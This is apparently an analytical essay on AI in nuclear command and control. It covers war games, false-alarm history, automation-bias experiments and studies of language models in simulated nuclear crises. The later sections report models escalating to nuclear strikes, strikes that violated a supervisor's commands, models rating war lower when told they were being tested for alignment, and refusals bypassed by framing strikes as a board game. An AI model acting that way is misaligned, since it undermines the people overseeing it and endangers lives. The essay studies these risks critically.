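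She also argues that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability, since poisoned data, stolen files and disabled power supplies also affected older computer systems. The consequences are different, because an alliance that relies on AI to see and decide could lose both abilities during a crisis. Her experts judged an attack by its target, damage and casualties, and did not think that using AI in an attack would by itself escalate a war.

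This argument is persuasive about how attackers get in, but less so about whether defenders would notice. Kunertova warns that in complex AI systems an enemy's interference may be hard to tell from a malfunction. She recommends that NATO hide the workings of its sensitive AI from enemies, which could make interference even harder to identify for any ally that cannot see those workings either, although she insists that the alliance must still be able to diagnose faults.

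Delegating authority to fire interceptors is a safer way to deal with slow consensus than delegating authority to strike the supposed launch site. Eisenhower drew a similar distinction between air defence and retaliation. Neither Lin-Greenberg nor Kunertova proposes delegating nuclear launches, but some players in a series of war games delegated them when they feared for their nuclear command system.

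### War games with a hacked nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up a revolt in a border region and takes over the region. In the second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 kinds of action. Nobody played the enemy, so every team faced the same situation.

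The teams differed only in what they read about cyber weapons in two handouts. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. The first group read that it had a way into the enemy's NC3 that would probably work and would stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. The second read that the enemy had the same ability against them, the third read both, and the fourth read neither.

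| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Attacked enemy NC3 with the cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can attack, and its own NC3 is safe | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| It can attack, and its own NC3 is vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| It cannot attack, and its own NC3 is vulnerable | 28% | No weapon supplied | 0% |
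| It cannot attack, and its own NC3 is safe | 28% | No weapon supplied | 0% |

Fear of losing control of their nuclear weapons did not make teams hurry to use them, though many scholars had predicted it would. No team used them in the first scenario, and in the second only teams with a cyber weapon did. Several players with a vulnerable system said they held back because they doubted their own weapons would work. The cyber weapon made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on its NC3. Just over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon planned to use one anyway.

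Only nine of the 97 teams that played the second scenario used nuclear weapons, so the gap in nuclear use between 21% and 11% reflects the decisions of only a few teams. Having a nuclear expert did not obviously make teams less likely to use nuclear weapons, since six of the nine had one, compared with about half of all teams.

Schneider and colleagues report that "many teams" reacted to a vulnerable NC3 by delegating or automating launch authority, but they do not give a number. One team planned to give "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the NC3 system, and planned to tell the enemy about the order. A third wanted to announce that every nuclear site could launch on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

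Players who spend three hours on an imaginary crisis face no consequences for writing "dead hand" on a form, and a real cabinet would have generals and lawyers advising it. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the weapon in the handouts unrealistically powerful, reasoning that if even such a weapon had no effect, a weaker one would not either. The games therefore show that people think of delegation and automation as responses to a hacked command system, but not how often a government would choose them.

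The scenario did not include allies, and adding them would make the second team's plan more dangerous. If an alliance's conventional and nuclear forces share channels, an enemy attacking an allied air-defence network might accidentally damage the NC3 system. Under that team's rule, commanders would then have orders to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### American bombs on allied aircraft

NATO had a simpler version of the linking problem around 1960. The United States had supplied nuclear weapons for allied aircraft and missiles, and Americans were supposed to keep custody of the weapons until a war began. In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, inspected the bases. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist who went with them, later recalled fighter-bombers with foreign markings standing ready with American bombs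 aboard, guarded by a single American sentry with a rifle.

Despite formal custody rules, an allied pilot who decided to take off had a flyable aircraft and a usable bomb. The committee recommended electronic locks. A 1965 newspaper article, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, reports that Kennedy did not grasp the situation until late 1961, when an official from the Atomic Energy Commission asked him, "do you realise that a Belgian pilot could start World War III?" The story comes from unnamed sources at the commission and is a little surprising, since the committee had already sent the president its report.

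Little had changed by April 1962. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a survey of allied bases, found that at air force sites with armed aircraft and missiles, the American custodians did not control who entered the fenced areas and were responsible only for accounting for the weapons. Allied personnel even helped to enforce on the Americans the rule that nobody should be alone with a weapon. The Kennedy administration had nevertheless just decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces, as officials told the committee's senior members on 1 May (*White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy*, 1962).

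Five weeks later Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American units. His order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), uses an early name for the permissive action link, or PAL. In March 1963 *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (National Security Council, 1963) gave the work top priority.

A PAL lets an allied pilot hold a bomb that cannot be used without a code held by someone on the American side. If the link between them breaks, the weapon stays locked, which is the opposite of how Perimeter responds. The drawback is that units near the border could not use their weapons if they were overrun while waiting for permission.

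How much control the lock gave the president depended on who held the code. Scientists at the Sandia and Livermore weapons laboratories had started work on the device on their own initiative, and they still needed to know, among other things, where in the chain of command the codes would be kept. If the codes were in Washington, nobody in Europe could use the weapons without hearing from Washington first. If a general in Europe held them, the lock would still prevent the Belgian pilot from using a weapon on his own, but the general could unlock it without Washington.

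## How often warning systems are wrong and what has caught the errors

A lock on a bomb gives no protection if the president sends the code because of a false warning. Supporters of human decision-making and supporters of automation disagree about how likely that is, and both cite the same few incidents. Supporters of human decision-making point out that people caught every known error, but supporters of automation can answer that those people were often making simple comparisons that a machine could make too.

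### Two possible threats a week

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the fullest public count of American alerts. It tallies the conference calls that command posts held to assess warnings. Duty officers held a missile display conference about any unusual signal. If the threat looked possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have added the president.

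| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The 147 possible threats averaged nearly two a week. None was an attack, and few were close calls. Other sources on the ground and in the atmosphere give off heat like that of a rocket engine, and a satellite that filtered them all out might also miss a missile. Faulty equipment also produced false data, which NORAD estimates happened two or three times a year because nobody kept records of such faults before June 1980.

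Two of the four threat assessment conferences are little known. One followed an alarm on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the West Coast indicated that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described picking up the phone at four in the morning, hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system", and wondering what to do with the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer considered calling in the defense secretary, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom had written in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that further investigation made this explanation less probable.

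"High confidence" meant that the radar was working. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with high confidence, and it was following a real object, a piece of falling space debris. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reports that in March 1980 Soviet forces fired four real missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands, and that the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

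### The test scenario of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed Soviet missiles on their way, 1,400 of them according to the National Security Archive. A test scenario had got into the live warning display, and the system automatically sent the false warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president.

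Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from satellites and radars, bypassing NORAD's computers. Those sensors were working normally and had detected no missiles. Officers noticed the mismatch within a minute, and the conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD's own assessment took eight minutes.

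Nobody has fully explained how the scenario reached the live system. Blair wrote that someone had left a tape in a backup computer, which later took over from the main ones. In an Air Force account, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, Smith blames testers who ran the exercise on the operational system. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that engineers could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. Smith also writes that commanders notified the president. But according to a source note in the U.S. Department of State's *National Security Policy*, Carter complained in a handwritten note on Brown's memo that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately".

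Brown's account suggests that recognising the 1979 tape did not require knowledge from outside the command system, contrary to what Lin argued. The officers compared a processed display with the raw sensor data, and software could do the same.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to confirm that the lines worked. It had the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. In early summer 1980, a 46-cent chip failed and began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

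The first burst, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. According to Brown's memo to Carter, the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles twelve minutes after the first false display, and soon afterwards 220 more that had supposedly landed. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed nothing, and NORAD's staff could not see what their computer was sending to everyone else. The Pentagon closed the conference after 32 minutes.

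Officers had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They told the senators' investigators that no sensor had detected a launch, that the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and that different command posts were seeing different numbers. A program could have checked for the first and third of these signs, but no designer had foreseen the failure, and NORAD added automatic checks on its outgoing messages only afterwards.

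People also acted automatically that week. SAC's duty officer had instructions to send the crews to their aircraft on any indication of a missile attack. On 6 June, NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault when the false missile indications returned, and SAC started its aircraft engines again. Under the new rules in the U.S. Department of Defense's *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC would wait until NORAD expressed at least medium confidence or the sensors themselves reported something.

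Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war. But the political scientist Scott Sagan thought officials might have launched bombers or worse if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reportedly woke to a call about 250 Soviet missiles, then heard that there were 2,200, and was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. The Archive and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) place this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. June fits better, because the hour matches and the numbers resemble that night's false counts of 200 and 2,020. If the June date is right, Brzezinski was preparing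 to recommend retaliation when the officers on duty already thought the missiles did not exist.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow in the first hour of 26 September 1983. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and NATO was preparing its Able Archer exercise (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle that made it look like rocket exhaust to the satellites.

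Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and he distrusted the satellites. He had helped write their software, and the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The ground radars, which Physics Today describes as more reliable, could confirm his judgment only some minutes later, when they showed nothing unusual.

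Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported a real attack, his superiors, the general staff and the Soviet leader would each have had to accept the report before any launch, and the radars would soon have shown no missiles. He later told the journalist David Hoffman that an alert had already gone to the general staff automatically, before he could judge it. His report was therefore advice to people who had seen the same alarm.

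Historians also disagree about what those people would have done with a confirmed warning. The National Security Archive calls Soviet nuclear strategy "largely undocumented". Blair believed that launch on warning became central to it as the warning systems improved. Other specialists think the Soviet Union still planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived. If so, a mistaken report would probably have led to an alert rather than a launch. Petrov's decision is good evidence that a person can doubt a machine for sound reasons, but the evidence that he prevented a war is much weaker.

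### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a rocket rising off northern Norway. Scientists had launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights, and its early path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The Russians were unsure for several minutes whether it was an attack, until the track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

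President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase, through which a Russian leader would authorise a launch, and most accounts repeat this. A Russian general who was on duty that day told Blair that officers had called off the alarm before anyone contacted Yeltsin. Yeltsin then "re-enacted" the event, he said, to look tough during the war in Chechnya. Blair did not choose between the versions. Both men had a reason to shape the story, and the general's was to defend the competence of his own service.

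Whether a machine would have fired in these four cases depends on what it measured.

| Incident | Trigger that reads one warning display | Trigger that needs both satellite and radar reports | Trigger with its own explosion detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Fires | Fires if it reads NORAD's processed data, since the test simulated both; otherwise not | Does not fire |
| June 1980 | Fires | Does not fire if it reads the sensors directly | Does not fire |
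| September 1983 | Fires if five missiles are enough | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| January 1995 | Fires if one missile is enough | Could fire, because the rocket was real | Does not fire |

Perimeter, as Blair and Yarynich described it, belongs in the last column, and these incidents give no reason to think it would have misfired. The incidents are a strong argument against any trigger that acts before weapons land, and the American system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed might have to act that early.

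### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

P(alarm) includes both true and false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over ten million days, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 990 of the roughly 11,000 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

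A second sensor of the same quality that fails independently would confirm 980 of the real attacks and only about ten of the false alarms, so two alarms together would mean a 99% chance of attack. But if a common-cause error, such as a fault in a shared computer, made the second sensor repeat half of the first one's false alarms, it would confirm about 5,000 of them, and two alarms would mean only a 16% chance of attack.

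| Chance of attack before any alarm | One alarm | Two alarms, independent sensors | Two alarms, shared fault | One alarm, independent second sensor silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 95% | 9% |

Every row assumes equally good sensors. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100, a single alarm is probably real, and a second sensor that detects nothing is no longer enough to rule out an attack. This is the danger that worries Sagan. The starting probability of an attack is also a guess, so leaders who overestimate the enemy's hostility will find a false alarm from the same faulty chip far more convincing.

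Engineers have sometimes been too quick to assume that sensors fail independently. In a 1970s study in the National Security Archive's collection, McDonnell Douglas called the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". In the example, the shared fault makes that chance 500 times as high, raising it from 1 in a million per day to 1 in 2,000. The 1979 test scenario contained simulated reports from both satellites and radars, so on NORAD's display the two appeared to agree.

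### What launch on warning adds

If a country plans to wait out an attack, a false alarm ends harmlessly when no missiles land, but under launch on warning somebody has to decide before missiles would land. In Blair's timeline, the president gives the order by about minute 17. On 3 June 1980, the Pentagon's screen began showing missiles at minute 12, and the conference ended at minute 32, by which time real missiles from Russia would have landed.

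Officials objected to launching missiles on warning alone long before the false alarms of 1979. A National Security Council study from around 1960 raised doubts about launching "irrecallable" missiles this way, since they could not turn back as bombers could. A furious McNamara reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary and Kennedy was president, even if it had to buy 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at the 1970 arms talks, asked his Soviet counterparts whether governments should fire "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals". Around the same time, a White House analyst noted that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false, though he expected a new satellite to give perhaps one false alarm a year.

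A Pentagon review panel went further in 1970, raising the possibility that no president could be sure an attack was under way without confirmation of nuclear explosions. Blair argued that the United States had once required such confirmation, and that planners weakened this safeguard when they added launch under attack to the war plan in the late 1970s.

Harold Brown supported the option because it might deter a Soviet strike on the silos, but in June 1980 he told Carter that the false alarms "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". The two views are compatible if the option is a bluff, or if a president would use it only after several independent sensors had reported a very large attack. Even if it is a bluff, crews have to rehearse it as though it were real.

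### The errors nobody reported

The known incidents are a poor sample because historians can study only errors that somebody caught and later disclosed. If an error had led to a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm for decades. Brown promised Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" while making repairs "with a minimum of publicity". A White House memo in U.S. State Department records opposed an outside study of the false alarms, partly because it might start "debates we cannot win" about weaknesses in the command system. Blair wrote that American warning failures continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. Much less is public about Soviet alarms, and almost nothing about Chinese, Indian or Pakistani ones.

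Even a complete list would prove little about safety, because serious alarms are so few. The four American threat assessment conferences and the alarms of 1983 and 1995 did not lead to war. But if each of these six alarms had carried a one in three chance of war, there would still have been about a 9% chance of avoiding war all six times. Disclosure can also exaggerate the danger, since dramatic accounts of an alarm spread further than dull ones, as the stories about Yeltsin and Petrov suggest.

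### Better sensors and AI

Engineers can lower the error rate. Within four months of the June 1980 false alarms, NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, and opened a separate site for testing software. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, an audit for Congress, found that these changes should prevent the same failures from recurring. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter, however, that an unrelated malfunction might still cause another false alert.

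AI could help with the routine work of assessing events like the 147 possible threats. A model could learn to recognise sunlight, falling debris and test launches, because sensors have recorded many examples of each. If it cut false alarms tenfold, to 1 day in 10,000, and still detected 99% of attacks, the chance that a single alarm in the example above meant a real attack would rise from 9% to 50%.

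No sensor has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so a model has to learn what one looks like from simulations. In November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a simulated attack. A model trained on similar scenarios might have rated it as a nearly perfect example of a real one, unless it also checked where the data came from. The lack of real data also makes testing difficult. To show with 95% confidence that a system gives a false attack warning less than once in 1,000 years, engineers would need about 3,000 years of operation without one. They can simulate those years much faster, but only with the faults they think to include.

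AI could also create a new shared source of error. If one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a flaw in that model could make two working sensors appear to confirm an attack that neither has detected.

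## Whether people still decide when machines prepare the decision

A human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person can disagree with the machine and sometimes does. When satellite and radar data agree, an officer has no obvious reason to object to a warning. Critics worry most about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgment.

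### What is in use and what is proposed

The known uses of AI in American nuclear command are narrow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, and that decision-support tools may follow "as confidence and capability grow". Cotton's tools for preparing options and Neuman's idea of letting AI route orders belong to that later stage. Air University's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability*, a set of Air Force research questions, leaves open whether AI belongs in nuclear command at all. According to TWZ, Air Force and Space Force officials say that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons, but they want humans "in or at least on the loop", and "on the loop" is a lower standard than "in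 the loop".

Conventional forces have gone much further. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes several systems that armies already use in war. The American Maven Smart System helps identify targets. With it, an Army corps needed twenty people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, senior commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes instead of hours or days. Ukraine uses Delta and similar software to combine battlefield data and recommend actions.

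Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. Early reports said that Lavender's operators had only seconds to review each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, more careful operators would not have made much difference, because commanders had decided to tolerate errors.

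The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They think this software has escaped scrutiny because officials assume that humans remain in charge.

### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some identifying features hidden. After each of these judgments, a supposed teammate usually gave an opinion, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the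 teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether it was right.

Participants switched about 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate depended on what they already knew about the technology.

| Background in AI | Switching rate at the lowest level | Peak rate | Rate at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
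| Familiarity (had heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, use of AI) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background relied on the AI most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding.

However, switching was not always a mistake, since about half of the advice was correct. Participants also averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on a machine than of who is misled by one.

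Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring the second. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. When the AI was wrong, the civilians switched to its answer about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to how often they switched.

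These results suggest that training can help, though the cadets were students and the researchers had surveyed the civilians three years earlier. The figures for algorithm aversion are less useful. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and civilians in 45%. But the cadets' figure is a share of 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, with a four in nine chance of advice, so about 524 such rounds would be expected. The 516 trials therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to reject.

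*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger and more realistic experiment published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike might cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's advice reduced the aversion. That would be an improvement only if the explanations also helped people recognise bad advice, since otherwise they would accept more of the system's mistakes.

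The harm done by wrongly accepting or rejecting a machine's recommendation depends on the situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ship's computer recommends firing at 100 tracks, of which 95 are missiles and five are airliners. An officer who rejects a tenth of the correct recommendations and four-fifths of the wrong ones saves four airliners but lets nine or ten missiles through, which could sink the ship. A president with submarines safely at sea can be far more suspicious of a warning, because the submarines can still retaliate later if it proves true, and launching on a false warning starts a nuclear war.

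People may also check a machine's advice less well in a warning centre than they did in the experiments. The advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, whereas a real warning system would be right on almost every shift. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Operators of a more accurate warning system may therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes, although it would make fewer of them.

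### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time. Its Aegis system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards them and had sent a military code. He had about four minutes to decide and gave permission to fire.

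The crew, who were expecting an attack, misread Aegis's data on a civilian airliner more than they knowingly overruled it. Aegis supplied an altitude and a code but left the crew to work out what the aircraft was. The large screens did not show altitude, so a sailor had to read it from a small display and call it out. Kahn and colleagues therefore oversimplify a little when they treat the case as algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output.

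The case shows that correct data can fail to reach the person who decides, and that a human at the last step can cause a disaster as well as prevent one. Whether Aegis in its most automatic mode would have spared the airliner depends on its firing rule. If the rule were to fire at any aircraft that approached from Iran and ignored radio warnings, Aegis would have shot the airliner down too, probably sooner. It would have held fire if the rule had also required a descent or a military code. The case is not evidence of automation bias, for which the Patriot crews of 2003 are a better example.

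### Language models in simulated crises

Officers will have fewer mistakes to catch if the advice is good, so researchers have also tested what language models recommend. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, play games in which a single model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 days. Each country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that every model escalated, in no predictable pattern. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback.

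In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China crisis game with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Both studies used models that are now obsolete. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar problems in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's commands. The study found that better reasoning did not remove these problems.

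*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed nuclear games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither side could see the other's current choice. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Actions at the nuclear levels had a 5% to 15% chance of being pushed up one to three steps by accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. The side that chose the higher action gained territory,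 and a large enough lead won the game.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In the next table, a game that a model played against itself counts as two appearances, so each model appears 14 times.

| Model | Used nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
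| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne attributes both cases to accidents that raised a lesser nuclear action to the top level, although three footnotes describe them as the model's own choice. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

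GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He concedes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. But a model that becomes less cautious as time runs short would be a poor adviser during a missile attack.

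Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, varied the country that had to decide, and repeated every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers.

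Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from repetition. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98^31) would include it. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, the scenarios and the rules.

### From a game to a command post

Payne's scoring favoured escalation. A side that conceded lost ground to any opponent that acted more forcefully, so it is not very surprising that no model conceded. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. In one scenario, the prompt for both leaders included the claims that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that launches after reading this may simply be following its briefing. But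 a frightened intelligence service could write a real briefing in much the same words.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a scenario that removed almost every strategic reason for restraint. The models advised a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent, win at once and face no retaliation. The prompt demanded victory and did not mention civilians. Five models launched in most runs under every condition, four of them nearly always. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when its side was level or ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs when its side was already winning, but never in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write out all its reasoning in English raised the 40% rate to 93%.

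Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. Games may therefore exaggerate how readily a model would recommend a strike to a real commander. But military planners also run games, and they could get around a refusal in the same way.

Other tests may make models look too peaceful. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values cut the average rating from about 21 to 7, and the rating fell for all 20 models. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties were the most important for 12 with it. A staff officer asking for options would not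 include that sentence, so a model that passed a safety test might still give more warlike advice in actual use. Chupilkin tested newer models from all three companies whose models were in Payne's games, which suggests that newer models are still sensitive to wording.

Users can also lower the risk by changing the prompt and settings. Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera's game on a small model with little safety training. Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut it by 48%. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation prompt, though there had been only about six across the ten original games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. But their results also mean that a careless or aggressive prompt could undo the improvement.

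Asking a model the same question again can also change its answer. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five runs agreed for only 43% of prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once would see a confident recommendation and might not suspect that a second try could produce the opposite. The answers also varied with the deciding country. Nuclear threats and use together made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

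Comparisons between models and people are weak. Payne had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions. The gap between Payne's 95% and the 9% of human teams that used nuclear weapons in Schneider and colleagues' war games is poor evidence that people are more restrained, because the human teams had no score to maximise and no opponent who replied. Lamparth's study put experts and models in the same game but left out nuclear weapons. None of the nuclear experiments measured whether an officer would take the model's advice.

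### The case for letting machines prepare the decision

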